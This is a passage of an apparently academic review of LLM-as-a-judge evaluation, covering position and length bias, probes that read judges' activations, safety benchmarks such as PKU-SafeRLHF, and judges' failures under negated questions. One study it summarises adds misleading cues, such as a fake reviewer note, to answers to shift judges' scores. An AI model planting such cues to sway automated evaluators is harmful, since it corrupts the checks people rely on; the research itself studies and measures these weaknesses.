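Position alone can decide many verdicts. *Disentangling and Mitigating Biases in LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation of Summaries* (2026) ran four judges on 1,200 pairs in both orders. When the judges had to choose, GPT-OSS-120b picked the same position both times in 24% of pairs, so its preferred summary changed with the order. DeepSeek-V3.1 had the highest rate, at 53%. Which position a judge prefers depends on the model. Earlier studies mostly found a preference for the first answer, but in *BayesJudge* (2026), Claude Haiku 4.5 chose whichever summary came second in 794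 of the 908 cases where order affected its choice.

Stronger judges also have questionable preferences. In *Aligning Autoresearch* (2026), Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.6 compared sections of academic papers written by human experts with sections written by the two models. They preferred the models' text in 63.5% to 84.6% of cases, depending on which model wrote and which judged.

When a judge picks the worse answer because it looks better, its activations may still contain a correct assessment that the misleading cue outweighed, or it may have no correct assessment at all. Mukherjee and Sitaram ran the largest direct test of these two possibilities.

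### Verdicts and probes on LLMBar

Mukherjee and Sitaram studied 64 models with public weights, from 0.36 to 405 billion parameters, on 14 existing datasets. Their main comparison covers 50 judges and eight benchmarks of answer pairs with human preferences. The hardest benchmark for the judges is the adversarial part of LLMBar, where the pairs are designed so that the worse answer looks better, for instance because it is longer or more polished.

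Each judge saw every pair in both orders. Suppose its margin in favour of answer A is $q+b$ when A comes first and $q-b$ when A comes second, where $q$ depends on the two answers and $b$ is a fixed bonus for the first slot. Averaging removes the bonus:

$$\tfrac{1}{2}\big[(q+b)+(q-b)\big] = q.$$

On LLMBar this correction lowered accuracy from 0.483 to 0.456. Mukherjee and Sitaram explain that position bias had partly masked length bias. Choosing by position alone is right about half the time, while choosing the longer answer is usually wrong on this benchmark. The same judges had a median accuracy of 0.89 on LLMBar's easy pairs, so most of them could do the task when appearances weren't misleading.

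Mukherjee and Sitaram fitted two probes to each judge. The lens probe applies the judge's own output step to the vector at every layer to get a provisional verdict from each. It then learns how much weight to give each layer. For a judge with 40 layers, it has only 41 adjustable numbers. The residual-stream probe uses the activations themselves, compressed to 48 numbers. They trained each probe on part of the benchmark and tested it on the rest, rotating the parts so that every pair was tested once.

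| Method on adversarial LLMBar | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Verdict, one order | 0.483 |
| Verdict, average of both orders | 0.456 |
| Lens probe | 0.758 |
| Residual-stream probe | 0.846 |
| Always pick the shorter answer | 0.799 |
| Residual-stream probe, surface features removed | 0.686 |
| The same, with shuffled labels | 0.507 |

The residual-stream probe beats the averaged verdict by 0.390, but simply picking the shorter answer beats the averaged verdict by 0.343. A probe can learn from LLMBar's labels that this rule works, but a judge has no way to learn this without labels. Labels help even without activations, because they show that these judges are usually wrong on LLMBar, and reversing their verdicts scores 0.544.

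### Content or length

To check whether the probe had only learned length, Mukherjee and Sitaram measured nine surface features, including length, position and formatting. They used regression to estimate the part of the activations that these features explained, subtracted it, and retrained the probe. Its accuracy fell from 0.846 to 0.686, against 0.507 with shuffled labels, so slightly more than half of its lead over chance remained. The retrained probe beat its shuffled-label control for all 50 judges.

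Regression of this kind removes only linear relations, so a probe could still use a nonlinear one, such as a jump in the activations whenever the first answer is much longer. A second control avoids this weakness by using a subset of LLMBar balanced for length. On that subset, the probe's accuracy was 0.684 and the averaged verdict's was 0.482. The two controls agree closely and leave a gap of about 0.20 that length doesn't explain, though another, unmeasured feature might explain part of it.

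Mukherjee and Sitaram's probes mostly didn't work on other benchmarks, although a probe that had learned a general sense of quality should. Accuracy fell by 0.29 when a probe trained on LLMBar was applied to RewardBench 2, another set of answer pairs. When they left out each benchmark in turn and trained on the others, the probe beat the judge's verdict on only one of eight. Pooling the training data across datasets produced a probe that transferred, but it gained only 0.03. This suggests that much of what the probes learned was specific to the benchmark, such as whether its surface cues pointed to the better or the worse answer.

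Maiya, Liu and colleagues (2025) provide better evidence for a signal about content in *Improving Preference Extraction In LLMs By Identifying Latent Knowledge Through Classifying Probes*. They trained probes only on LLMBar's ordinary pairs and tested them on the adversarial ones, so the probes could not learn from examples that the better-looking answer loses. Both the probes and the prompted verdicts were less accurate on the adversarial pairs. For Llama 3.1 70B, the probes lost less accuracy than the verdicts on all but one of the adversarial subsets, and other judges showed the same general pattern.

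Maiya and colleagues build their probes from paired texts, as contrast-consistent search does. One text ends by stating that Choice 1 is better, and the other that Choice 2 is. The probes use the difference between the two texts' activations at the final token. A supervised probe is a logistic regression fitted to these differences. An unsupervised probe needs no labels and uses the direction along which the differences vary most.

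On three datasets of text quality and three of common-sense reasoning, the unsupervised probes agreed with the labels better than verdicts averaged over both answer orders did, except with the smallest Qwen model. The probes also transferred well to other tasks. One from Llama 3.1 70B, fitted to comparisons of news summaries, scored an F1 of 0.99 at choosing the more sensible ending to a short story. (F1 combines the share of positive predictions that are right with the share of positives found, and 1 is perfect.) The supervised probe fitted to the same summaries scored 0.87, apparently because training on labels had tied it more closely to the original task.

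These results are the best reason to think that some judges' activations contain a usable preference that their verdicts don't fully reflect. The unsupervised method still depends on quality being the most prominent difference between the two texts. Maiya and colleagues acknowledge that a prompt can make another feature more prominent, the same weakness that Farquhar and colleagues demonstrated in contrast-consistent search.

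### Eight benchmarks, two of them related to safety

The table gives Mukherjee and Sitaram's averages over 50 judges. The first column of numbers is the accuracy of a classifier that uses only the lengths of the two answers. The gap is the residual-stream probe's accuracy minus the averaged verdict's accuracy.

| Benchmark | Length only | Verdict, one order | Verdict, averaged | Probe | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
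| RewardBench 2 | 0.96 | 0.620 | 0.684 | 0.907 | +0.223 |
| LLMBar, adversarial | 0.80 | 0.483 | 0.456 | 0.846 | +0.390 |
| RewardBench, easy | 0.77 | 0.690 | 0.815 | 0.879 | +0.064 |
| MT-Bench | 0.62 | 0.626 | 0.697 | 0.756 | +0.059 |
| Chatbot Arena | 0.59 | 0.566 | 0.616 | 0.631 | +0.015 |
| JudgeBench | 0.52 | 0.516 | 0.545 | 0.548 | +0.003 |
| PKU-SafeRLHF | 0.51 | 0.564 | 0.608 | 0.647 | +0.039 |
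| HH-RLHF | 0.49 | 0.551 | 0.582 | 0.555 | −0.027 |

Each example in PKU-SafeRLHF records which of two answers was preferred for safety. A judge that saw the answers in only one order was right 56.4% of the time. Averaging its verdicts over both orders raised this to 60.8% without labels or access to activations. The residual-stream probe reached 64.7%, so more than half of its apparent lead over the one-order verdict comes from the verdict's position bias. The lens probe reached 62.2%, only 1.4 points above the averaged verdict. Length doesn't predict the labels here, so a simple preference for short or long answers can't explain the remaining lead. But that lead is small, and Mukherjee and Sitaram calculated their confidence intervals for the lead over the one-order verdict, which is the weaker baseline.

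HH-RLHF contains human preferences about helpfulness and harmlessness. The residual-stream probe scores 55.5% on it, slightly above the one-order verdict at 55.1%. The averaged verdict, at 58.2%, beats both that probe and the lens probe, which scores 56.3%. So HH-RLHF, one of the two safety-related benchmarks, shows no gap when the verdict is averaged over both orders, and the gap on the other is a tenth of the one on LLMBar.

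These low figures may partly reflect the labels, since people often disagree about which answer is better. When they do, neither a probe nor a verdict is likely to match the labels reliably. *JudgeBreak*, a benchmark with 95 evaluation settings, includes two sources of preference data with this kind of disagreement, and every method levels off at about 57% on them.

### Predicting where the probe will help

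Mukherjee and Sitaram call the accuracy of the length-only classifier the surface-confound score. They suggest calculating it from a small labelled sample before deciding whether to fit a probe. Across the eight benchmarks, the score and the lens probe's gain over the one-order verdict had a Spearman rank correlation of 0.90, where 1 would mean identical rankings. The correlation stayed between 0.86 and 0.96 when they left out any one benchmark, and the scores from one run predicted the gains in a second run with a correlation of 0.95. Across all 400 combinations of judge and benchmark, a score 0.1 higher went with a gain about 0.05 larger.

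They interpret this as a failure of the judge's output, in which surface cues distort the verdict but the preference can still be read from the activations. But the correlation could also appear if the judge never assessed quality at all. The gain here comes from the ordinary lens probe, before any surface features are removed. Where length predicts the label, a probe that can read length from the activations will do well, so its gain will tend to rise with the score. The evidence that the activations contain something besides length comes from the length controls and the transfer tests, and the correlation adds little to it.

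A high score also doesn't mean the verdict is wrong. On the easy part of RewardBench, length alone gets 0.77, but the averaged verdict gets 0.815, and the residual-stream probe adds only 0.064. As a rule of thumb, Mukherjee and Sitaram recommend a probe when the score is above about 0.75, and otherwise averaging the verdict over both orders. By that rule, neither PKU-SafeRLHF nor HH-RLHF needs a probe.

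### Scoring one answer at a time

Guard models usually label one item at a time, with no second answer to compare. Mukherjee and Sitaram expected a probe to have no advantage in this format, because position and relative length can't bias the judgment of a single answer. They tested this on Samiksha and Pariksha, two benchmarks in Indian languages where people had scored answers against a rubric. The correlations with the human scores were all close to zero. On Samiksha they were −0.006 for the judges' scores and +0.017 for the probe, and on Pariksha they were +0.013 for the judges' scores and −0.053 for the probe.

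The probe showed no clear advantage, as predicted. But the judges' own scores were also unrelated to the human scores, so the probe had no working verdict to improve on. The judges may have had no useful assessment of these answers at any layer, or the 80 human scores per benchmark may have been too few and too noisy to detect one. The result is weak evidence about a guard model that performs well and makes occasional mistakes.

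Lai, Zheng and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond the Surface*, found an advantage for internal information in the same format. Their method combines the logits for each possible score from every layer, instead of using only the last layer. According to Mukherjee and Sitaram, this improved the correlation with human scores across six models, and the middle and upper layers matched human judgments better than the last one did. They see no contradiction, because in their view internal information helps whenever the output stage introduces the error, and badly calibrated scores are another way for that to happen.

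*Reference-Free Rating of LLM Responses via Latent Information* (Girrbach, Su and colleagues, 2025) shows how much of the problem comes from having judges give whole-number ratings. Twelve judges rated each answer ten times with some randomness, and even the most consistent gave their own most common rating only 70–80% of the time. Ratings also clustered near the top of the scale, so many good and bad answers tied.

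They then compared the written rating, on a scale of 1 to 10, with three finer scores: the average of the possible ratings weighted by the judge's probability for each, the probability of "yes" when the prompt asks whether the answer is good, and the score from a linear probe. On ten benchmarks that test whether the preferred answer gets the higher score, Phi-4's written ratings averaged 0.74, while its weighted rating and the better of two probes both reached 0.80. For Qwen3 14B, the written rating reached 0.74 and the weighted rating only 0.64, but the probability of "yes" and the probe both reached 0.78. In both judges, a score computed from the output did as well as the probe, provided that the researcher chose the right one.

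The probes did worse on HHH-Alignment, the benchmark closest to safety, which tests for helpful, honest and harmless answers. Phi-4's better probe scored 0.76 there, compared with 0.83 for written ratings and 0.89 for weighted ones. The probes' scores also correlated less well with human and GPT-4 ratings. For Phi-4, the best average correlation was 0.47 using a probe and 0.59 using either written or weighted ratings.

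On JudgeBench, Mukherjee and Sitaram's probes scored 0.548, which is near chance, while Girrbach and colleagues' probes for Qwen3 14B reached 0.90. The studies used different judges, training data and ways of presenting the answers, and it isn't clear which of these caused the difference. An estimate of what the activations contain evidently depends a great deal on how the researcher reads them.

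In *Rethinking LLM-as-a-Judge*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026) applied probes to four small models with 0.6 to 8 billion parameters. The probes predicted scores for five aspects of a solution, such as logic and fluency, much better than the models' own written scores did. Training a probe typically took fewer than 100 examples of each score. The scores used as correct labels came from a larger judge, DeepSeek-V3, so the probes may also reproduce its mistakes. The results therefore show that a small model's activations can be used to replace an expensive judge, but not that the small model had assessed the answers correctly.

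### Changing the verdict from inside

To find out which activations influence the verdict, Mukherjee and Sitaram ran 41 judges on each pair of answers twice, swapping the answers in the second run. They then copied the final token's vector at one depth from the second run into the first. For each judge, they tried ten depths and recorded the shallowest one at which the copy changed the verdict for most pairs. The median was 58% of the way through the network, or about layer 23 in a judge with 40 layers.

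They also applied the judge's output step to earlier layers to see where the final verdict becomes readable. It first became readable at a median depth of 0.91, or about layer 36. In 34 of the 39 judges with both measurements, the verdict could be changed at an earlier layer than the one where it could first be read this way. The middle layers therefore hold information that later layers turn into the verdict, but in a form that the output step doesn't yet translate. This is one reason a trained probe can find things in the middle of a network that the output step misses.

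The 0.58 figure applies to whichever verdict the judge was about to give, right or wrong, so it doesn't show that a correct preference exists at that depth. How early a judge's verdict could be changed was also almost unrelated to how much a probe improved on that verdict (correlation 0.06).

Mukherjee and Sitaram found that position bias depends partly on a small number of attention heads, the parts of a layer that move information from one token to another. Switching off the most important heads reduced the bias by 33–54%, while switching off random heads reduced it by about 3%. Switching off heads selected on one benchmark reduced the bias by 51% on others. Length bias lay along a direction in the residual stream, and removing that direction changed their measure of the bias from 0.41 to −0.11.

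Removing length bias left the judges' agreement with human labels unchanged, so the experiment doesn't support the idea that judges form a correct preference that length bias then outweighs. If they did, removing the bias should have raised agreement. The removal may have damaged something else, though, or the correct preference may have been too weakly connected to the output to determine the verdict.

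Maiya and colleagues tried the opposite intervention, removing the probe's direction from the last token at every layer and asking for the verdict again. On MT-Bench, the F1 score changed by at most 0.03 in five judges. They consider this evidence that the judges don't use the direction their probes find, but an unchanged verdict after this kind of removal is weak evidence. Their probe also reads a token that already names a choice, so it may detect how the model reacts to a stated preference, which could differ from how the model forms one. Neither study settles whether judges use the signal that probes recover.

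In *Judge Circuits Explain Format-Induced Inconsistency in LLM-as-a-Judge*, Feldhus, Baeumel and colleagues (2026) examine why a judge can give inconsistent assessments when only the output format changes, for example from a rating to a category. They traced the connections inside the model that affect the verdict and found that different judging tasks share a small set in the middle and late layers. Disabling this set made judgment collapse, but in most models it harmed factual knowledge less than disabling a random set of the same size. The exception was Gemma-3-12B, whose ability to verify facts suffered more than in the random control. The inconsistency between formats came from later connections specific to each format. This supports the possibility that a judge forms one assessment and expresses it badly. But that assessment can still be wrong, and the study examined whether verdicts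 were consistent between formats, not whether they matched the correct labels.

In *Inside the Unfair Judge*, Xu, Li and colleagues (2026) studied judges that score one answer from 1 to 10. They added seven kinds of cue to answers without changing the content, such as a note that 87% of reviewers had found the answer unhelpful. Negative cues lowered the average score for all seven judges, from a drop of 0.36 points for GPT-4.1 to 0.94 for Qwen3-14B. Positive cues had much smaller effects. For Llama-3.1-8B, the negative reviewer note lowered the score by 1.56 points on average, and even a note that 92% of reviewers had found the answer helpful lowered it.

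In three judges with accessible activations, Xu and colleagues found that each type of cue shifted the activations along a few directions, about three to five per type in Llama-3.1-8B. Adding the main direction to the activations for an answer without the cue reproduced the biased score. Subtracting it when the cue was present brought the score close to the one the judge gave without the cue. Random directions of the same size had less than a tenth of the effect, and the direction for a different bias had an effect in between. These shifts therefore influence the score. Undoing them makes the judge consistent with its own verdict without the cue, but that verdict may be wrong.

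### Spotting unreliable verdicts

Activations can also help predict when a verdict is unreliable, though this doesn't settle which answer is right. In *Will the Judge Flip?*, Shaik, Villuri and Doboli (2026) trained a linear probe to predict from a single run whether the judge would change its choice if the two answers were swapped. They got the labels by running the judge in the other order, so they needed no human preferences. Verdicts that changed with the order agreed with JudgeBench's reference answers 47–51% of the time, compared with 60–69% for verdicts that stayed the same.

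The probe used the activations just before the verdict. On 534 JudgeBench pairs, its AUROC ranged from 0.621 for Llama-3.1-8B to 0.850 for Qwen3-8B. Shaik and colleagues found that, across four judges, the probe's AUROC was 0.062 to 0.113 higher than that of a classifier combining the verdict margin, the judge's stated confidence, answer lengths and the choice itself. Without retraining, the probe had an AUROC of 0.685 to 0.853 on MT-Bench.

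This comparison avoids two of the usual problems, because the classifier built from outputs had the same labels as the probe, and the probe worked on a second benchmark. The activations contained information about the verdict's stability that these outputs didn't reveal. That information might reflect the two answers being close in quality, or the judge strongly favouring the answer in one position. Shaik and colleagues don't claim that the judge uses it.

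Mukherjee and Sitaram did something similar for correctness, keeping only the choices with the highest confidence. They combined the accuracies from keeping different numbers of choices into one score. On LLMBar, the score was 0.822 with the probe's choices and confidence and 0.431 with the judges' verdicts and margins, because the judges' most confident verdicts were often wrong. The probe scored only slightly higher than the judges on PKU-SafeRLHF (0.697 against 0.677) and lower on HH-RLHF (0.592 against 0.622).

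Xu and colleagues could also predict when a cue would lower a score by at least one point. A linear classifier using their bias directions had an AUROC of 0.82 on three benchmarks not used in its training, while a language model given only the text had 0.63. A more flexible classifier did better on the training benchmarks but fell to 0.75 on the new ones.

### Giving the judge better prompts and the same labels

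Mukherjee and Sitaram compared the lens probe with several simple remedies on six judges and four benchmarks, with 256 human labels available to each method. The ordinary verdict averaged 0.568. Taking a majority vote over five samples raised this to 0.581, averaging both orders raised it to 0.600, and telling the judge to ignore length and position raised it to 0.617. The lens probe averaged 0.682. Its lead came entirely from LLMBar and RewardBench 2, where it beat these methods by 0.17 to 0.21. On JudgeBench and Chatbot Arena, it was 0.01 to 0.05 worse.

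An instruction to ignore length and position makes fairly weak use of 256 labels. *JudgeBreak* tests a stronger use, in which an automatic optimiser improves GPT-5.4's prompt. Probes on Qwen3-32B averaged 78.1% across the paper's 95 settings, compared with 70.1% for the best reward model (a model that outputs a quality score instead of text) or for GPT-5.4 with a plain prompt. Optimising the prompt narrowed the gap on some tasks, but GPT-5.4's verdicts still depended on the order of the answers, and it trailed the probes on the hardest creative and specialised tasks.

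Much of the probes' 8-point average lead comes from large wins in some settings, as they won only 43 of the 95. On creative writing with expert labels, they reached 96% accuracy, while the reward models were right only 11–15% of the time. Choosing the best layer for each task added 8 points on average, about as much as the lead itself, and that choice requires labels. The comparison is also between different models, so it doesn't show that Qwen3-32B's activations contain more information than its own verdict.

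*Aligning Autoresearch* uses examples in another way, optimising a rubric on papers with high-quality human sections and then giving it to the judge. On new papers, judges using this rubric scored the human writing above the models' writing, reversing the original result. This change in the verdict didn't require access to activations.

Fine-tuning gives the judge the labels directly. Mukherjee and Sitaram compared the lens probe with LoRA, a method that trains a small set of added weights, on four judges with 256 labels:

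| Benchmark | Verdict | Lens probe | LoRA fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLMBar, adversarial | 0.437 | 0.774 | 0.881 |
| JudgeBench | 0.547 | 0.537 | 0.537 |
| PKU-SafeRLHF | 0.667 | 0.592 | 0.753 |
| Average | 0.550 | 0.634 | 0.724 |

Fine-tuning the judge on the same labels beat the probe by 0.107 on LLMBar and by 0.161 on the safety benchmark, PKU-SafeRLHF, where the probe did worse than the verdict it was meant to improve. The labels evidently helped the judge, but the probe's small set of weights couldn't extract a better safety preference from the existing activations.

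Fine-tuning can also make a judge less accurate. In a separate test, Mukherjee and Sitaram retrained all the weights of Mistral-Small-24B on 3,349 labels. Its accuracy on 590 held-out pairs fell from 0.700 to 0.659, while a lens probe on the original model reached 0.753. On PKU-SafeRLHF, retraining reduced accuracy from 0.716 to 0.569, while the probe reached 0.707, close to the accuracy of the original verdict. Mukherjee and Sitaram used default settings without tuning them, so they don't conclude that probes beat fine-tuning in general.

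Maiya and colleagues found a clearer advantage for probes. With 5,000 training examples, their supervised probes outperformed both LoRA and full fine-tuning on three Gemma 2 models, though they expect fine-tuning to overtake probes with enough data. These findings and Liu and colleagues' mixed results on factual questions suggest that whether probes beat fine-tuning depends heavily on the training recipe and the number of labels.

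In their last experiment, Mukherjee and Sitaram used the judges to produce training data. They labelled the same pool of answer pairs three times, using a judge's verdicts, a probe on that judge, and human labels. They trained small models on each version with direct preference optimisation, which trains a model to favour the preferred answer in each pair. On held-out LLMBar pairs, a model with 1.5 billion parameters scored 0.463 after training on verdicts, 0.787 after training on the probe's labels and 0.825 after training on human labels. With a larger model, the scores were 0.625, 0.775 and 0.863. On RewardBench 2, where the verdicts were already good training data, using the probe's labels instead raised the score by at most 0.026.

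The improvement on LLMBar is large enough to matter in practice, even with only 80 test pairs. But always picking the shorter answer scores about 0.80 on this benchmark, close to what the smaller model achieved with the probe's labels. That model may have learned to recognise better answers or to prefer shorter ones. A further run with labels from the shorter-answer rule, followed by a test on pairs of equal length, would help to show which.

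## Judges asked the same question in negated form

A judge should reach the same conclusion whether its prompt asks "Is this answer safe?" or "Is this answer unsafe?", although the word it has to write changes. The same applies when a prompt redefines the answer words, for example by making "No" mean that an answer is correct. Language models often get such prompts wrong. Because the item being judged stays the same, researchers can check whether the judge's activations under these prompts still contain the assessment it gives when asked plainly.

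*Isolating a Language Model's Judgment with a Label-Free Subspace* (Jang, Lee and colleagues, 2026) reports the most detailed test of this kind. It found that the judge's internal assessment usually survives when the question is negated, but an ordinary probe can reflect that assessment even less accurately than the verdict does.

### How often models mishandle a negation

In *Syntactic Framing Fragility*, Elkins and Chun (2026) asked 23 models whether they agreed with decisions in 14 ethical dilemmas, for example that a character should, or should not, rob a store. They counted both agreement with "should" and disagreement with "should not" as endorsing the action. Eight small open models endorsed the action 29% of the time with the "should" wording and 80% with the "should not" wording. The rates were 25% and 40% for eight US commercial models, and 31% and 27% for seven Chinese ones.

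The small models disagreed 71% of the time when the prompt used "should" and 80% of the time when it used "should not". Elkins and Chun describe the 80% as in effect an endorsement of robbery. But the models mostly wrote "disagree" to both versions, so a simpler explanation is that their answers depended mainly on the mention of a robbery and little on the word "not".

Individual models differed widely. Elkins and Chun scored each model by the difference between its highest and lowest endorsement rates across four wordings, averaged over the dilemmas. Gemini 3 Flash scored 0, GPT-5.1 scored 0.20 and Claude Haiku 4.5 scored 0.71. Grok 4.1 scored 0.48 without written reasoning and 0.23 with it. Two of the four wordings state conditional trade-offs and may not be equivalent to the plain "should" and "should not". The dilemmas have no agreed answers, so the scores measure only consistency. *When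 Prohibitions Become Permissions* (2026), an earlier audit of 16 models by the same researchers, reported a similar figure for open models, which endorsed prohibited actions 77% of the time under simple negation.

The problem persists in newer models. In *How Do LLMs Change Predictions Under Negation?*, Yoon, Lim and colleagues (2026) asked eight models questions such as "What is not the capital of Spain?" When Claude Sonnet 5 had answered the original question correctly, it gave the same answer to the negated version 40% of the time. GPT-5.6 Luna did so 52% of the time. The six open models repeated an answer more often when they had been more confident of it. These rates probably overstate how often a judge would fail, because people rarely ask for something that is *not* a capital, while "Is this unsafe?" is an ordinary question.

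Models also struggle when the meanings of answer labels are swapped. In *Definitions, Label Names, or Demonstrations?* (2026), Mishra, Gupta and colleagues had models classify political texts after moving each category's definition to a different label. Mistral-7B followed the new definitions in only 3–13% of cases, depending on the dataset, and kept to the original labels in 21–56%. Fine-tuning on the original labels strengthened the old associations by 5 to 29 percentage points across all six combinations of model and dataset. *When Better Codebooks Are Not Enough* (2026) reports low scores under swapped definitions for every prompting method tested, even on a task with only two labels. A safety judge told that "No" means safe may therefore answer according to what "No" usually means after a question about safety.

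### Why an ordinary probe fails too

Jang and colleagues used four main judges, with 7 to 14 billion parameters, from the Qwen2.5, Llama and Mistral families. In the correctness task, each model answered questions from four datasets and then judged its own answers. In the safety task, it judged answers from BeaverTails, a dataset of answers that people had labelled safe or unsafe. A third task asked whether one statement follows from another. Each prompt gave the question, then the answer, then the instruction, and only the instruction changed.

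They fitted a probe using the ordinary question, "Is the proposed answer correct? Answer Yes or No." The probe's direction was the difference between the two classes' average final-layer vectors just before the verdict. They then applied the probe unchanged under other instructions.

The vector this probe reads may carry the judge's assessment, but the judge also uses it to produce the next word. Under the ordinary question, "correct" always goes with "Yes", so a difference of class averages mixes the assessment with the choice of word.

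In a simplified example, each vector has two numbers. The first represents the judgment (1 for safe, −1 for unsafe), and the second represents the word to write (1 for "Yes", −1 for "No"). The judge in this example is always right.

| Item | State under "Is it safe?" | State under "Is it unsafe?" |
|---|---|---|
| Safe answer | (1, 1) | (1, −1) |
| Unsafe answer | (−1, −1) | (−1, 1) |

The class averages under the ordinary question differ along $w = (1,1)$. A probe along this direction scores the safe answer $1+1=2$ and the unsafe one $-2$. Under the negated question it scores both 0 ($1-1$ for the safe answer and $-1+1$ for the unsafe one), so it doesn't separate them, although the judge is still right about both. The direction $(1,0)$ would separate them under either question.

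The two parts of the vector needn't be equally strong. If the judgment has strength $a$ and the word has strength $b$, the probe points along $(a,b)$ and the safe answer's negated state is $(a,-b)$. Its score is then

$$(a,b)\cdot(a,-b) = a^2 - b^2,$$

which is negative when the word is the stronger part. The probe then ranks the items backwards. This happened with Qwen2.5-14B on TriviaQA, where the probe's AUROC fell from 0.859 to 0.174 when the question changed to "Is the proposed answer incorrect?" The verdict hardly changed, going from 0.855 to 0.853.

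A judge that ignores the negation writes the same word as before, which reverses its verdict. Because the word is the same, the judge's internal state stays close to its state for the original question, and the probe keeps working. On MMLU, a set of multiple-choice exam questions, negation lowered the score of Qwen2.5-7B's verdict from 0.757 to 0.351, but the probe's score only from 0.779 to 0.733. Across all combinations of model and dataset, the probe's score tended to fall more under negation when the model wrote the right word more often (Spearman correlation 0.62). A probe's failure on a negated question may therefore be a sign that the judge has understood the question.

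### Removing the word from the probe

The repair requires finding the direction that carries the word, without knowing in advance where it is. Jang and colleagues do this by comparing the judge with itself. They run it on item $i$ under two instructions, $a$ and $b$, and subtract one state from the other:

$$d_i = h_i^{(a)} - h_i^{(b)}.$$

Anything the two states share cancels out, including the judgment if the instruction doesn't change it. Subtracting the average difference over all items then removes any shift that is the same for every item, which wouldn't change the ranking anyway. The ranking depends only on how the instruction's effect varies from item to item.

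The centred differences become the rows of a matrix $D$, and a singular value decomposition, $D = U\Sigma V^\top$, sorts the directions in activation space by how much the differences vary along them. The leading ones become the columns of a matrix $E$, which spans what Jang and colleagues call the expression subspace. To decide how many to keep, they estimate the directions separately on two halves of the data and take the largest number on which the halves closely agree. The median was eight, in a space of several thousand dimensions. The last step removes these directions from the probe:

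$$w_{\text{isolated}} = (I - EE^\top)\,w.$$

In the example, the differences are $(1,1)-(1,-1) = (0,2)$ for the safe answer and $(-1,-1)-(-1,1) = (0,-2)$ for the unsafe one. Their average is zero, and they vary only along $(0,1)$. With that as the single column of $E$,

$$(I - EE^\top)\,w = \begin{pmatrix}1 & 0\\ 0 & 0\end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix}1\\ 1\end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix}1\\ 0\end{pmatrix},$$

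and the repaired probe scores the safe answer 1 and the unsafe answer −1 under both questions. Jang and colleagues call the repaired probe's score the isolated judgment.

The title's "label-free" applies only to $E$, which is estimated from pairs of states for the same item. The probe $w$ is still trained on correct labels under the ordinary question. The method also needs examples of negation. For the correctness task, $E$ came from five ordinary answer formats plus pairs of plain and negated questions from the other two tasks. When Jang and colleagues left out those pairs, the score on negated correctness questions was 0.733, compared with 0.802 when they were included. The estimate never used negated questions from the task being tested, so the method does transfer between tasks, but it still relies on negated questions from other tasks.

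### What the repair recovers

The table gives AUROC against the correct labels. The correctness figures average fourteen combinations of model and dataset, and the safety figures average the four models. The last column gives results for a probe that Jang and colleagues trained with labels under the instruction being tested.

| Task and instruction | Plain probe | Verdict | Isolated judgment | Probe refitted there |
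|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness, ordinary question | 0.815 | 0.788 | 0.818 | 0.815 |
| Correctness, negated question | 0.650 | 0.665 | 0.802 | 0.805 |
| Correctness, "No" for correct | 0.640 | 0.617 | 0.781 | 0.805 |
| Correctness, "False" for correct | 0.665 | 0.593 | 0.787 | 0.803 |
| Correctness, "0" for correct | 0.787 | 0.769 | 0.809 | 0.810 |
| Safety, ordinary question | 0.903 | 0.894 | 0.902 | 0.903 |
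| Safety, negated question | 0.480 | 0.782 | 0.891 | 0.881 |
| Safety, "No" for safe | 0.522 | 0.793 | 0.885 | 0.894 |
| Safety, "False" for safe | 0.756 | 0.702 | 0.890 | 0.884 |
| Safety, "0" for safe | 0.803 | 0.869 | 0.893 | 0.894 |

The most striking safety figure, the rise from 0.480 to 0.891, compares a broken probe with the repaired one. The judge's verdict scored 0.782 on the same negated question, so the repaired probe, which reads the judge's activations, beat the verdict by 0.109.

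But the judge did much better on the ordinary safety question, where its verdict reached 0.894, slightly above the isolated judgment under negation and only 0.009 below the plain probe. Rewording the question would therefore have recovered everything the repair did, without labels or access to activations. On correctness, the isolated judgment under negation scored 0.802, which is 0.014 above the ordinary verdict. The judges' verdicts on negated questions didn't reflect their internal assessment, but that assessment was hardly better than their verdicts on ordinary questions.

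Isolation is more useful to someone who can't choose the question or who wants one probe to work across many prompts, but even they have other ways to get it. Jang and colleagues fitted a probe on labelled states from two letter formats, one in which A meant correct and one in which B did. The letter cancels in the average, much as it does in $E$, and this probe reached 0.794 under the negated question. A logistic regression tuned on the ordinary question reached 0.732, so part of the plain probe's collapse comes from its use of class averages. However, the tuned probe did worse than the plain one on the letter formats.

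Several controls support the claim that the improvement is specific to $E$. Removing $E$ raised the probe's median AUROC under negation by 0.093, whereas removing a random subspace of the same size left it unchanged, and removing the directions along which the states vary most lowered it by 0.087. Erasing the information about which instruction the judge had received had no effect, as expected from the example, because a uniform shift does not change the ranking. Removing three directions estimated from negated pairs worked about as well as removing the full subspace.

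The correctness results could still reflect the difficulty of the questions, because each judge assessed only one of its own answers per question. Jang and colleagues ruled this out by giving the judges one correct and one incorrect option for each multiple-choice question, so knowing which questions are hard doesn't help. When the question was negated, the verdict scored 0.574, the plain probe 0.518, and the repaired probe, which isolates the judgment, 0.827. The verdict on the ordinary question scored 0.881, again higher than the repaired probe.

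The repair also worked on models not used to develop it. On the negated question, with predictions written down beforehand, Gemma-2-9B's verdict scored 0.753, the plain probe 0.545 and the isolated judgment 0.798. In Qwen2.5-32B, the plain probe fell to 0.42, and the isolated judgment scored within 0.007 of a refitted probe.

### When the judge contradicts itself

A probe trained on correct labels might find a signal that the judge doesn't use in reaching its verdicts. To test this, Jang and colleagues instead trained the probe on the judge's own ordinary verdicts, removed $E$, and applied the resulting probe to states recorded under the negated question. It predicted the judge's ordinary verdicts with a median AUROC of 0.924 and its verdicts under negation with a median AUROC of 0.675. These figures measure agreement with the judge's verdicts, whether or not those verdicts were correct.

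They then kept only the items on which the two verdicts contradicted each other. In five of thirteen combinations of model and dataset, the judge contradicted itself on more than half of the items. On the contradictory items, the isolated judgment predicted the ordinary verdict with a median AUROC of 0.953 (range 0.760 to 0.995).

Jang and colleagues take this as direct evidence that the judgment stays the same when the verdict changes, but the evidence is weaker than it looks. Two yes-or-no verdicts contradict each other exactly when the judge writes the same word both times, for instance "Yes" to "Is it correct?" and "Yes" to "Is it incorrect?" A probe that detected only the word the judge was about to write would therefore also predict the ordinary verdict on those items. The judge may also have missed the "in-" and answered the ordinary question again, in which case its internal state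 would resemble its state on the ordinary question.

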